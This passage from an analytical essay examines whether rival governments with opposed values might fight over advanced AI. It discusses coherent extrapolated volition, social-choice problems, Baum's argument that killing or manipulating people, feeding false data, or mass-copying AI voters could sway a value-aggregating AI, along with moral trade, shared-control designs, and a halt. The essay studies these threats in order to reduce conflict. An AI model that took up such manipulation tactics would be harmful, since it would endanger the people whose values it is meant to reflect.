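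CNAS adds that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, which could be slow or too expensive. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the winner could not conquer the states that have them. It might still be able to dominate its own citizens and the many countries without such weapons. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States.

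Values matter more here than on any other route. If one of the two liberal governments won, it would have little reason to force its laws on a country that already had them. But shared values would not remove the danger entirely, because rulers also kill to stay in power. Stalin's government executed nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, among them many loyal communists.

### Hostility that blocks cooperation against other dangers

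In the fourth route, two hostile powers stop sharing information and can't agree on rules for dangerous AI. A small group then uses a freely available model to design a deadly virus, and the virus spreads before other countries know about it. Neither power has to attack the other or gain a decisive advantage for this to happen.

Fearon worries more about people using AI to make pathogens than about new weapons for great powers. If everyone could make and release a highly infectious pathogen, he says, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. States have better reasons to hold back, since a victim could retaliate and the disease could infect the attacker's own population. He therefore thinks China and the United States may have a common interest in limiting access, as the United States and the Soviet Union had in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But the same AI would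 help develop medicines, so governments would find it hard to detect forbidden work without blocking useful research.

Brundage describes a period in which only the most advanced models can give such people much help. Common standards for testing and releasing those few models could extend this period while countries improve their defenses, but the leading powers would waste it if they refused to talk to each other.

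RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally released an AI-generated virus and caused a pandemic while several states and other groups were racing to acquire similar weapons. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A country can build some of that alone, but it will detect a foreign outbreak much sooner if the foreign government reports it.

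The weakest part of the argument is the claim that hostility would prevent the most important cooperation. The Soviet Union proposed a global campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1958, during the Cold War, and the United States later became one of its main supporters. The last natural case occurred in 1977. Yet the Soviet Union also violated a treaty it had signed by running a huge secret biological weapons program that included work on smallpox. States with opposed values can therefore cooperate against a disease and still deceive each other about it.

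Shared values don't guarantee cooperation either. In March 2021 Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 Covid vaccine doses to Australia, a friendly democracy, because Europe was short of supplies. This kind of selfishness would remain between the two liberal governments. The religious and liberal governments might also read each other's warnings as propaganda, or requests for inspections as spying.

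### What do the published probabilities measure?

The available estimates cover parts of these routes. Burdette and Demelash judge that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but they do not estimate how many people it would kill. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 percent of AI researchers in a 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This result concerns when such a system might exist and does not address whether people could stop it.

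*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported forecasts of catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of causing one by 2100 and AI a 2 percent chance. Specialists in each risk put the chances at 8 percent for nuclear weapons and 12 percent for AI. The forecasts date from 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI.

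None of these figures covers the whole chain from disagreement about AI values to catastrophe. The nuclear forecasts include wars over territory, and the AI forecasts include accidents that involve no rival. We also cannot multiply the figures together, because the steps are not independent. For example, a government willing to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centers is also more likely to keep escalating. To isolate the effect of values, forecasters would have to estimate each route twice, once for rivals who strongly object to each other's plans and once for rivals who only want to win.

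## Would an AI that follows everyone's values remove the reason to fight?

An AI that followed everyone's values would probably lower the stakes of the race to build it, because losing would no longer mean living under a rival's rules. But somebody would still have to decide whose values count and how to combine them, and different answers would favor different groups. A badly chosen rule could reward mass killing, for example by counting only the values of people still alive, so that a group would gain influence if its opponents died.

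### What the AI would work out

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposes an AI that does what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but fail to get him what he wants. The AI would correct such mistakes for all of humanity, including mistakes about morality.

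The AI would act only where people's corrected wishes agree. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60 percent of people could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 percent. Preventing something would also take less agreement than steering everyone toward a particular future. Yudkowsky was unsure whether to build these two rules in from the start. If people's wishes had nothing in common, the AI should shut down safely.

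The procedure is only a starting point, since the system would replace itself if people would want a different AI, a legislature or no AI at all. So if the liberal government in the invented case built such an AI, the government would not be writing liberal law into it. Religious courts would close only if people everywhere, once better informed, would largely agree to close them.

### Advice for an enemy

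To show that bitter enemies could accept this design, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence. They still want to destroy Israel and the United States, but they are cautious people who fear that their own errors could ruin the future of Islam. The thought experiment then runs as follows:

1. The programmers ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, so that even he would not ruin that future.
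2. One suggests telling him to follow the Qur'an. Another replies that he would never take that advice.
3. They therefore look for advice that he would also want them to follow, and that could correct errors neither side knows it is making.
4. Yudkowsky puts himself in the atheist's place. He thinks they would tell him to rely on what he would believe if he knew more, and not on what he believes now.
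5. They could not persuade him to consult only Muslims, so they would ask him to consult the whole world. Since only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would also ask him to look far enough ahead for everyone else to accept Islam, as they expect people would.

Both sides end up recommending the same AI, and each expects it to prove them right.

The argument doesn't cover anyone who wants to own the world or who isn't afraid of being wrong. Yudkowsky asked whether the remaining, cautious projects would still have something to fight over, and answered, "I honestly don't know." He thought they could agree not to care as long as they didn't know either.

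Those exceptions may cover many of the groups most likely to fight. A government that believes God has revealed the law has little reason to let an AI correct it. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) explains why such disputes are hard to settle. If one friend wants to ski and the other wants to snorkel, neither is mistaken and they need a compromise. If they disagree about whether a cinema is open, they need to find out the truth. In moral disagreements, it is often unclear whether people need a compromise or the truth. The religious government might think that a worldwide consultation can't determine God's law, just as a vote can't determine whether a bridge will hold.

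Robinson adds that people can disagree about any method based on what they would accept under ideal conditions. They may dispute what those conditions are, what people would choose under them, and why that choice should bind anyone now.

### Agreeing before anyone knows the result

Yudkowsky restated the proposal years later in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. In this version, the AI does what most existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider every argument and understood themselves perfectly. He considers this far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI. Instead, rivals could agree now to pursue it later, once a simpler AI had dealt with the most urgent dangers.

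He compares them to two scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, or with a figure in between. But both might accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence. Arbital notes that such an agreement is easier to reach before the AI has produced an answer.

Overconfidence makes war more likely in Fearon's bargaining model, but here it would make war less likely. In the earlier example, full control of the future is worth 1,000 to each government and a war is worth 480. If each government thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a better-informed humanity would choose its rules, each expects 700 from the AI and prefers it to war. If the religious government lowers its estimate to 40 percent, it expects 400 and would rather fight. This calculation assumes that one government gets everything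 and the other gets nothing. A mixed result that let both societies live by their own rules would be easier to accept.

Keeping the answer secret may therefore help keep the peace, but it is dangerous because nobody could catch a fatal error in the design. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a compromise in which one person, the "Last Judge", would look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no. Each government would then care a great deal about who that person was.

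The later version also gives the project's contributors a veto. Yudkowsky worries that 90 percent of people might turn out to be selfish even on reflection, and content with a world where they could own and hurt artificial people. Contributors would therefore vote on whether to run the result, with votes weighted by contribution. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated selves that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. If they rejected that too, the AI would shut down.

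The veto protects the builders from a result they would abhor. But a rival government that contributed nothing would have no say in the veto, so it would still have a reason to build the AI first.

A reader argues in a comment under the article that equal votes for everyone alive would take away most of the influence that researchers, investors and regulators have now, which seems an odd way to avoid conflict with them. The reader suggests that the natural way to prevent conflict is to give each party enough influence that it has no reason to break away.

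The same problem applies to states. If the AI counted people equally, the United States would have about 4 percent of the say and China about 17 percent. If it weighted countries by economic output at market prices, the United States would have about a quarter and China about a sixth. An American government that expected to win the race would give up a great deal of influence by accepting an equal vote for each person.

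### Why there is no neutral way to count

Yudkowsky wanted AI to take its values from humanity. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, replies that society has no single combined view for an AI to discover. Any procedure for turning many people's views into one group decision, known as social choice, depends on three earlier decisions: whose views count, how to find out what those people value, and how to combine the results. Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs them before it can combine anyone's views. Similarly, women in the United States first gained the vote because men, who already had it, voted to extend it to them.

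#### Standing

People have standing if their views count in the social choice. Children are a difficult case. About a quarter of people are under 15, and most democracies don't let them vote. Baum points out that leaving them out could change an AI's values, for example because young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. So the liberal government would have a reason to include the young, and the religious one would have a reason to exclude them.

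#### Measurement

Measurement means finding out what each person values. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI would conclude that she values speed if it watched her drive, but that she values saving energy if it asked her. Yudkowsky's AI would instead work out what she would think after reflection, but its designers would have to decide how long she reflects and whether she does so alone or with others.

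Reflection can also lead to conclusions that most people would reject. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned his way to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out.

Even measuring people's present views is hard. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of decisions about who should receive a kidney, found that models of individual participants did not accurately capture how those participants decided. Combining such models can't produce an accurate picture of the public's views.

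#### Aggregation

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that aggregation, or combining individual views into one, can fail even when everyone's views are perfectly clear. This could happen if three equally large blocs had to choose an AI's first priority.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Protect nature | End poverty | Settle space |
| Y | End poverty | Settle space | Protect nature |
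| Z | Settle space | Protect nature | End poverty |

Suppose people are divided equally into three groups, X, Y and Z. X and Z prefer protecting nature to ending poverty, X and Y prefer ending poverty to settling space, and Y and Z prefer settling space to protecting nature. Whichever goal the AI chooses, two thirds of people would prefer the same alternative.

If the AI compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on the order. Space wins if the AI starts by comparing nature with poverty, nature wins if it starts with poverty and space, and poverty wins if it starts with space and nature. Each bloc therefore has a reason to fight over the order.

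The AI could break the tie by measuring how strongly people care, as Yudkowsky suggested. It would then need a common scale for different people's feelings, but sacred values can't be placed on one. If one person would never accept heavy pollution and another would never accept limits on driving, the AI would face two infinitely strong, opposing preferences. It could cap the strength of all preferences, but that would misrepresent what these two people believe.

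Giving weight to strong feelings can also reward cruelty. Yudkowsky had favored a kind of parliament in which minorities could concentrate their influence on what they cared about most, so that vegans, for example, could protect animals without seizing control of the AI. In 2023 he added a warning to the article, crediting Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that if bargaining fails, a lottery makes one person dictator. Suppose also that 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. The other 99 percent can expect at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, from the lottery. They would do slightly better to give the cruel minority everything in return for a promise not to create the hell.

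*Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that many ways of combining moral views can also violate a very modest requirement, that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. It explains the result as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a population reverses in the pooled data.

Some researchers have hoped that methods from social choice could guide AI where moral philosophy remains unsettled. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that this only moves the moral decisions to a less visible place, and they support Seth Baum's conclusion. They discuss an AI moderator that must decide whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Its designers could ask people about that photograph, or ask how much weight to give to historical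 importance and to the protection of children. The two surveys might lead to opposite decisions, so someone has to choose which one to follow.

### When the fight moves to the count

In 1854 the US Congress tried to settle whether Kansas would allow slavery by letting the settlers decide. This gave supporters and opponents of slavery a reason to fight over who the voters would be, and both sides rushed people into the territory. In an election the next year, thousands of men crossed over from Missouri to vote, and more than twice as many votes were cast as there were eligible voters. The two sides set up rival governments, and dozens of people died in the fighting.

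Yet a dispute over counting may be much less dangerous than one over whose values rule. Suppose both governments accept an AI that follows everyone's values, and each thinks its own counting rule is worth 100 more than its rival's. The stakes then fall from 1,000 to 100. In the earlier example, the government that expected to fall behind would attack at stakes of 1,000 but wait at 100.

This is the best argument for Yudkowsky's proposal as a way to keep the peace, and it doesn't require a perfect counting rule. But it requires each government to trust that its rival is really building such an AI, which would probably take some form of negotiated control. The stakes also have to stay low under the rule they choose, and under some rules they might not.

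### Killing people to change the result

Baum argued in 2024 that if an AI follows the values of everyone alive, a group can change what it does by killing people who disagree. The AI would still be working as designed when it acted on the survivors' shared values.

In his main example, one country spends its resources on AI and another on weapons. The first country finishes an advanced AI and, out of fairness, gives every living person equal standing. The second country then kills everyone in the first, so the AI follows the second country's values. The first country's fairness gave the second something to gain by attacking. If the first country had written its own laws permanently into the AI, killing its citizens would not have changed those laws.

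Under simple majority rule, an attacker would only have to kill enough opponents to gain a majority. In a world of eight billion people, a bloc with 49 percent of the population would have to kill just over 160 million. A bloc with 30 percent would have to kill more than 3.2 billion.

Baum expects the general prohibition on murder to deter most such killing, and he notes that usually only states can kill on the necessary scale. States would have no reason to do so over an ordinary AI, but they might if an AI were powerful enough to decide the world's future, because a state could prefer mass killing to permanent rule by values it rejects. A state might also misjudge the consequences, as governments did when they planned nuclear wars for decades before anyone knew about nuclear winter.

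Past killings would affect the count too. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the population of the Americas if not for genocide. They also tend to give more weight to nature and to future generations. An AI that counted only the values of living people would follow the conquerors' descendants more closely because the conquest succeeded.

A group could also change the result without killing anyone. Baum's list includes forced assimilation, sterilization, voter intimidation, loaded survey questions, hacking and feeding the AI false data. Re-education camps might work less well against Yudkowsky's AI, since it would not rely on people's present beliefs alone. Killing people would still work, because his proposal counts only people who are alive.

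#### Copying AI voters

Creating supporters may be easier than killing opponents. Baum points out that if AI systems have standing, someone could produce them in huge numbers by copying software onto new hardware. If there were 100 billion copies and eight billion people, the copies would have 93 percent of the votes. Other groups would then have a reason to make their own copies, or to destroy the data centers running their rivals' copies. A hacker who found a flaw in one copy might also be able to change the votes of all of them.

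The designers could avoid this by denying AI systems any standing. But if some AI systems have interests that matter morally, doing so would exclude most of the beings affected by the decision. Baum compares this exclusion to apartheid South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to the black majority.

### Could better rules remove the incentive?

Baum thinks designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good influence from bad, but he leaves the details to later work. The four rules below, which he did not propose, would each make some attacks pointless but leave something else to fight over.

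The AI could count everyone who was alive on a fixed date in the past, so that nobody could gain votes by killing people or copying AI systems afterwards. But the choice of date would affect each region's share of the votes. Europe had about 22 percent of the world's people in 1950 and has about 9 percent now, while Africa's share has risen from 9 to 19 percent. The AI would also have to reconstruct the views of people who had since died, and an attacker could destroy the records it needed.

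The AI could count all the dead, which would also restore the votes of people killed in past conquests. By common estimates, more than 100 billion people have ever lived, so the dead would outvote the living by more than ten to one. Most of the dead left no record of what they valued. The religious government might welcome this rule, and the liberal one would probably reject it. Arbital discusses including the dead but favors counting only the living, partly because the dead can't withdraw their political support.

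A third option is to give each nation or religion a fixed share of the vote, whatever its size, so that killing half of a group would leave its share unchanged. But a conqueror could spare a thousand loyal members and let them cast the whole group's vote. Groups would also have a reason to split, since two churches would get two shares. And large groups would object, as Californians might to having the same number of US senators as Wyoming, which has less than a sixtieth of California's population.

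Finally, the AI could ignore the values of anyone who had tried to manipulate the count. It would then have to decide whether to exclude only the leaders who ordered a massacre, or also the soldiers who obeyed and the citizens who paid taxes. A state might fake an atrocity and blame its rival to get the rival excluded. People would also disagree about what manipulation is. Baum notes that teaching ethics also changes people's values, which he considers good. The religious government might think missionary work is good for the same reason, while the liberal one might call it indoctrination.

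Baum also suggests giving up social choice, wholly or in part. For example, an AI could maximize happiness and consult people's values only where doing so would reduce happiness only slightly. Killing opponents would no longer change the AI's goal. But the designers would have chosen that goal for everyone, which brings back the original dispute about whose values the AI should follow.

### Would a state really do this?

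A state would have to believe several unlikely things before it killed a population to change an AI's values. One is that the AI would keep to its rule of following everyone's values after the massacre. The people who built it might have added a secret exception, or might change the rule while they were dying. The attacker would also have to expect its own surviving citizens to want what its leaders want. Yudkowsky's AI would go by what those citizens would think if they knew more, and many might be horrified by what their government had done.

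The timing of such an attack is also a problem. If the AI was already running and powerful, the people under attack would still count, and nearly all of them would want it to protect them. If the AI was unfinished, the attacker could try to capture it and rewrite its rules, which would give the attacker more control than killing voters would. If the victims had nuclear weapons, the attacker might also lose much of its own population.

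Such a massacre seems much less likely than a preventive strike on an AI project, a scenario that requires fewer assumptions. A state strong enough to carry out the massacre could also threaten war unless the designers adopted the counting rule it wanted.

The milder forms of manipulation are far more likely. Politicians already redraw electoral districts, make it harder for their opponents' supporters to vote and spend heavily on propaganda to win elections they can contest again a few years later. They would have a much stronger reason to do so if an AI were going to count people's values only once.

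## Could deals, shared control or a halt lower the stakes?

Rivals could lower the stakes by trading what matters less to them for what matters more, building one AI that serves them both, promising the loser a share of the gains, letting many AIs with different values exist side by side, or agreeing not to build superintelligence. Most of these arrangements would fail if one side later became strong enough to ignore what it had agreed to.

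### Trading across moral views

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade that differences in moral views make possible. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, while her friend Paul cares about global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. She starts giving 1 percent of her income to the poor on condition that he stops eating meat. Neither has changed the other's mind, but both think the deal makes the world better.

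People with directly opposed aims can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send all the money to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can make sense even if each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. In Rebecca's view, the two campaign gifts would have the same net effect as $500 for her side, whereas the deal sends $2,000 to Oxfam. She should agree if a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as in her campaign. Two governments that spend equal sums on racing each other are in a similar position.

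Control of space might allow a much larger trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, imagine that most people want a pleasant, familiar world, while a smaller group of utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get most of what it values if, for example, the Milky Way provided 95 percent of what the majority values but only 1 percent of what the utilitarians value.

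| Outcome | Value to the majority | Value to the utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| The majority takes everything | 1 | 0 |
| The utilitarians take everything | 0 | 1 |
| They split every galaxy equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| They trade | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Even if war did no damage, the majority would need more than a 95 percent chance of winning to prefer it to the trade, and the utilitarians would need more than 99 percent. If both sides were sure to keep to the trade whoever built the first superintelligence, neither would mind losing the race. Step 2 of the argument would then fail, because advanced AI would no longer raise the stakes of their disagreement.

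The two governments in the invented case have less to trade because both want authority over the same laws, but they might still find a deal. Suppose the religious government gets 70 percent of what it values from keeping religious law for its own people, and the liberal one gets 70 percent from knowing that anyone may leave. A deal that kept the religious courts and opened the borders would give each government 70 percent of what it values, compared with an expected 50 percent from an even chance of winning everything.

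#### Trust and threats

Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle, and he divides it into two problems. In his example, Victoria has to believe both that Paul has given up meat and that he wouldn't have done so anyway. Friends might have done each other the favor for nothing, but Ord thinks they can often trust each other's word about whether they would have. Hostile governments can't rely on each other's word, although neither expects many free concessions from the other.

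The first problem is harder for governments. Ord suggests that traders check on each other regularly, or deposit money that they lose if they cheat. Neither method would restrain a government that had gained a decisive advantage, because nobody could punish it for cheating. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, but rivals would need such a contract before either of them had a superintelligence.

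Threats are a more disturbing problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who cares about them a lot. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

Even a small risk that someone carries out such a threat could outweigh the gains from trade. Suppose a deal is worth 0.95 to Bob, but he rates a future full of tortured animals at −10. If the deal leaves Alice able to create that future, and there is a 10 percent chance that she will, its expected value to Bob is 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.145, so he would rather have nothing. He might also decide to fight now to keep Alice from getting the resources to threaten him.

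Ord discusses a milder version, in which someone starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. He replies that if such offers made things worse overall, people would stop making them. Ord's reply doesn't help Bob much, since Alice may carry out her threat even if he refuses to pay. A law against threats would help more, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that everyone would accept one or that it would last.

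Moral trade is still rare, although legislators often trade votes. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in different states to swap votes. In 2000, a supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely contested state could vote for Al Gore in exchange for a Nader vote in a safe state. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to let Republicans and Democrats redirect matching political donations to charity. It closed before making any trades, apparently because of doubts about election law.

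### One AI with two masters

Rivals could instead build a single AI that works for both of them. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch asked how such an AI should balance the wishes of parties such as two nations. He hoped that easier negotiations would make a shared system more attractive than separate, hurried projects. If the governments chose to share, they would not be racing each other, so the argument would fail at step 3.

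A simple design would give each side a fixed weight, such as one half, and have the AI maximize the weighted sum of what the two sides want. Critch proved that this can be wasteful if the sides disagree about facts as well as values. An efficient policy, also called Pareto optimal, is one that nobody can improve for one side without making it worse for the other. To be efficient, the AI must do two things:

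- It must use each side's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that side.
- It must multiply each side's weight by the probability that side had given to what the AI has since observed.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Their robot's sensors will show the cake as either red or green. Alice is 90 percent sure it will look red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed right, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer the second policy, and a robot that gives their preferences fixed weights can't do as well for both of them.

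The weights can shift quickly. Suppose the religious government thinks there is an 80 percent chance that crime will rise in any city that relaxes religious law, and the liberal government puts the chance at 20 percent. The AI then watches three cities relax the law. If crime doesn't rise in any of them, and the forecasts were independent, weights that started equal become 64 to 1 in favor of the liberal government.

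#### Would the losers still accept it?

The religious government would have signed willingly, because it expected its forecasts to come true. Now it would own half of an AI that did almost nothing it wanted. In the earlier bargaining example, a war was worth 480 out of 1,000 to each side, so the government would have a strong reason to break the agreement if war was still possible. It might even attack after the first bad result, to avoid losing more influence after the second.

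The rule could also seem unfair. A government that was wrong about crime rates would also lose influence over how people should live, even if it wasn't wrong about that. Critch's theorem shows only that two sides who each trust their own forecasts would miss out on gains if they refused to bet, not that accurate forecasters have better values.

Limiting the bets could keep the loser from abandoning the deal. Suppose that after the robot sees the cake, the loser will wreck the robot unless they can still expect at least 10. The robot could toss a coin to decide whether to give the winner the whole cake or cut it in half. The winner can then expect 25 and the loser 10. Before the robot looks, Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10, or 23.5. This is less than the 27 they would expect without the limit, but more than the 20 they would get from always cutting the cake in half.

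Critch lists related problems he had not solved. An AI that served only one side would also be efficient by his definition, so the sides need a separate way to choose the starting weights. Each side must also get at least what it could get without a deal. Governments would have a reason to lie, since one might get a larger starting weight by exaggerating how well it would do alone, or misreport its beliefs to make the AI's decisions seem more important to it. The design also assumes that engineers can align an AI with a single side's wishes.

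### Joint projects and guaranteed shares

In a joint project, rival states would develop advanced AI together. Under benefit sharing, they could work separately, but the winner would owe the others part of the gains. Either arrangement could weaken step 2 of the argument by making it less bad to come second.

Giving the loser a small share of the benefits would do little to reduce the risk. In the simplest race model described earlier, two teams at the highest level of enmity face a 75 percent risk of disaster. If the teams care only about their share of the benefits, the risk falls to 67 percent when the winner must give the loser a fifth, and to 25 percent when it must give two fifths.

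Expectations about the rival matter as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table of payoffs to set out the case for racing, which they reject. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing is better whatever the other side does. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters, but the numbers can still illustrate how a guarantee works:

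- If a lone racer must hand over 1.5, it keeps 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get from joint restraint. A side that expects its rival to hold back will therefore hold back too. A side that expects its rival to race will still race, because it gets 2 that way and only 1.5 otherwise.
- If a lone racer must hand over more than 2, which is over half its prize, holding back is better in both cases.

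Money may not help if the dispute is about sacred values. The Iranians who held nuclear energy sacred liked a deal less when it came with $40 billion. If an AI was closing a religious government's courts, that government might react the same way to an offer of a fifth of the AI's profits.

#### Designs and precedents

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would give up their bombs only after inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first. Either order would have left one side vulnerable in the meantime, and the plan failed.

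A more successful precedent is Intelsat, the satellite organization that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Intelsat's members paid for the satellites and voted in proportion to their shares. The United States had a reason to join because it started with 61 percent and so kept most of the control. But the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own network. A similar AI project might unite countries that already trust each other while alarming the rival they are most likely to fight.

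AI firms could also sign a contract to give away a growing share of their profits if those profits ever became enormous compared with the world economy. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this arrangement, called the Windfall Clause, in 2020. A firm gives up very little by signing early, because it will probably never earn that much.

Such promises may not last until they matter. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and promised everything above the caps to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it removed the caps and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares. That stake is very valuable, but the original promise would have been worth far more if AI ever made OpenAI as rich as its founders had imagined.

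A state with a decisive advantage would find it easier to change the terms of a deal. Sharing control of AI development could therefore be safer than promising to share the profits. For example, two governments could put their chips in a neutral country and divide the access keys, so that neither could run the AI without the other.

Each government in a joint project would still worry that the other had a second, secret one. Inspectors and satellites have a good chance of finding a secret project if a competitive AI requires a vast data center. But if a few thousand chips in an ordinary warehouse are enough, the joint project may just give a government a way to learn what its rival knows.

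### Many AIs under common rules

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, reject the search for one set of values that every AI should follow. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They doubt that people would agree on a single morality even after unlimited discussion, which is a hope they associate with coherent extrapolated volition. In their view, societies stay peaceful because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise let people who disagree live together. They want AI to follow four principles:

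- **Contextual grounding:** An AI should know enough about its surroundings to behave suitably there.
- **Community customization:** Each community should shape the norms of the AIs it uses, within limits that the wider society sets.
- **Continual adaptation:** AIs should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- **Polycentric governance:** Users, developers, platforms and regulators should each make some of the decisions, so that nobody makes them all.

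One company could still train a general model with basic safety limits and let others adapt it. A comedian's assistant could then write rude jokes that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant. Similarly, the religious and liberal governments could each run an AI under its own laws. The side that finished second would keep its way of life, which would lower the stakes at step 2.

#### Disputes at the borders

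Communities often make demands on outsiders. Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and environmental groups that lobby for laws binding everyone. They expect institutions to keep managing such clashes. They also accept that people with different values may need some shared prohibitions, such as the ban on war crimes.

The two governments might disagree about what belongs on that list. If the religious government's courts punished people for leaving the faith, the liberal government might find this as intolerable as a war crime. Among the liberal government's citizens, separate AIs would then lower the stakes only for those who care mainly about how they themselves live.

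Leibo and colleagues also point out that any common effort to make AI safe has to get started and then keep going. States may hesitate to join until others do, and once it is under way, each has a reason to contribute less and rely on the others. Rules among many AIs would face the same two problems.

#### What religious toleration suggests

The history of religious toleration gives some idea of how long such an arrangement might last. Ord mentions the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a *modus vivendi*, which the parties keep because it is useful, and an "overlapping consensus", which they keep because they think it is right. The Edict of Nantes was mostly a *modus vivendi*, and the French crown revoked it once the Protestants were too weak to resist.

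In England, toleration gradually became a matter of principle. The Toleration Act of 1689 allowed many Protestant dissenters to worship freely, but it left out Catholics, Jews and people who denied the Trinity. In 1858 Parliament let practicing Jews take seats in the House of Commons, although they were too few to force the majority to admit them. So a dominant group can tolerate others without fearing them. But this change took almost 170 years, and the two governments in the invented case have about one year.

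If one group gained a decisive advantage before then, the others would depend on its goodwill. This could happen quickly. Suppose ten groups start with equal power, and nine become 10 percent more powerful each year while the tenth doubles its power each year. The tenth will be stronger than the other nine combined in less than four years.

Leibo and colleagues think the main risk from advanced AI is that one actor or close coalition, human or artificial, will gather overwhelming power. They propose building institutions that monitor and punish attempts to do so, rather than relying on any one AI to have perfect motives. This is sensible while power is fairly evenly spread, but they say much less about how an institution could react in time to a group whose AI was rapidly improving itself.

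### A halt

Yudkowsky and his fellow AI theorist Nate Soares think the question of whose values AI should follow is a distraction for now. In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody can yet give an AI any particular goals, so whoever builds a superintelligence will lose control of it and everyone will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments urgently need to decide whether to rush ahead, and that the separate question of what to do with a safe superintelligence can wait. They think discussing the second question now encourages leaders to see a prize that doesn't exist. They also argue that people who disagree about religion and politics can still agree that they don't want to die. They still favor coherent extrapolated volition as an eventual answer to the second question, but they don't want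 arguments about it to delay a ban.

In the earlier formula, winning is worth *p* × *S*, the chance that alignment works times the group's stakes. If *S* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.01, winning is worth only 0.009, even to a government that abhors its rival. If *p* is 0.5, winning is worth 0.45. So their argument is persuasive only to people who share their pessimism about alignment, because a more hopeful government still has a reason to race.

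A halt would stop the race at step 3, but the danger could return if researchers used the time to make alignment more reliable. The winner could then expect an AI that followed its values, so winning would again be worth something. In the earlier example of a joint pause, a state that thought a disaster nine times as bad as winning was good had no reason to build AI while the risk of disaster was above 10 percent. Once research had lowered the risk below that, the state would have a reason to break the pause. Governments would therefore need to settle whose values the AI should follow before the halt ended, even if they could safely ignore the question at the start.

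#### Could a halt itself cause a war?

Governments might have to use force to uphold a halt. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. A country that was behind when the halt began might think it preserved its rivals' lead. People who expect AI to cure their diseases, or who welcome machine successors, would object to the halt because of their values.

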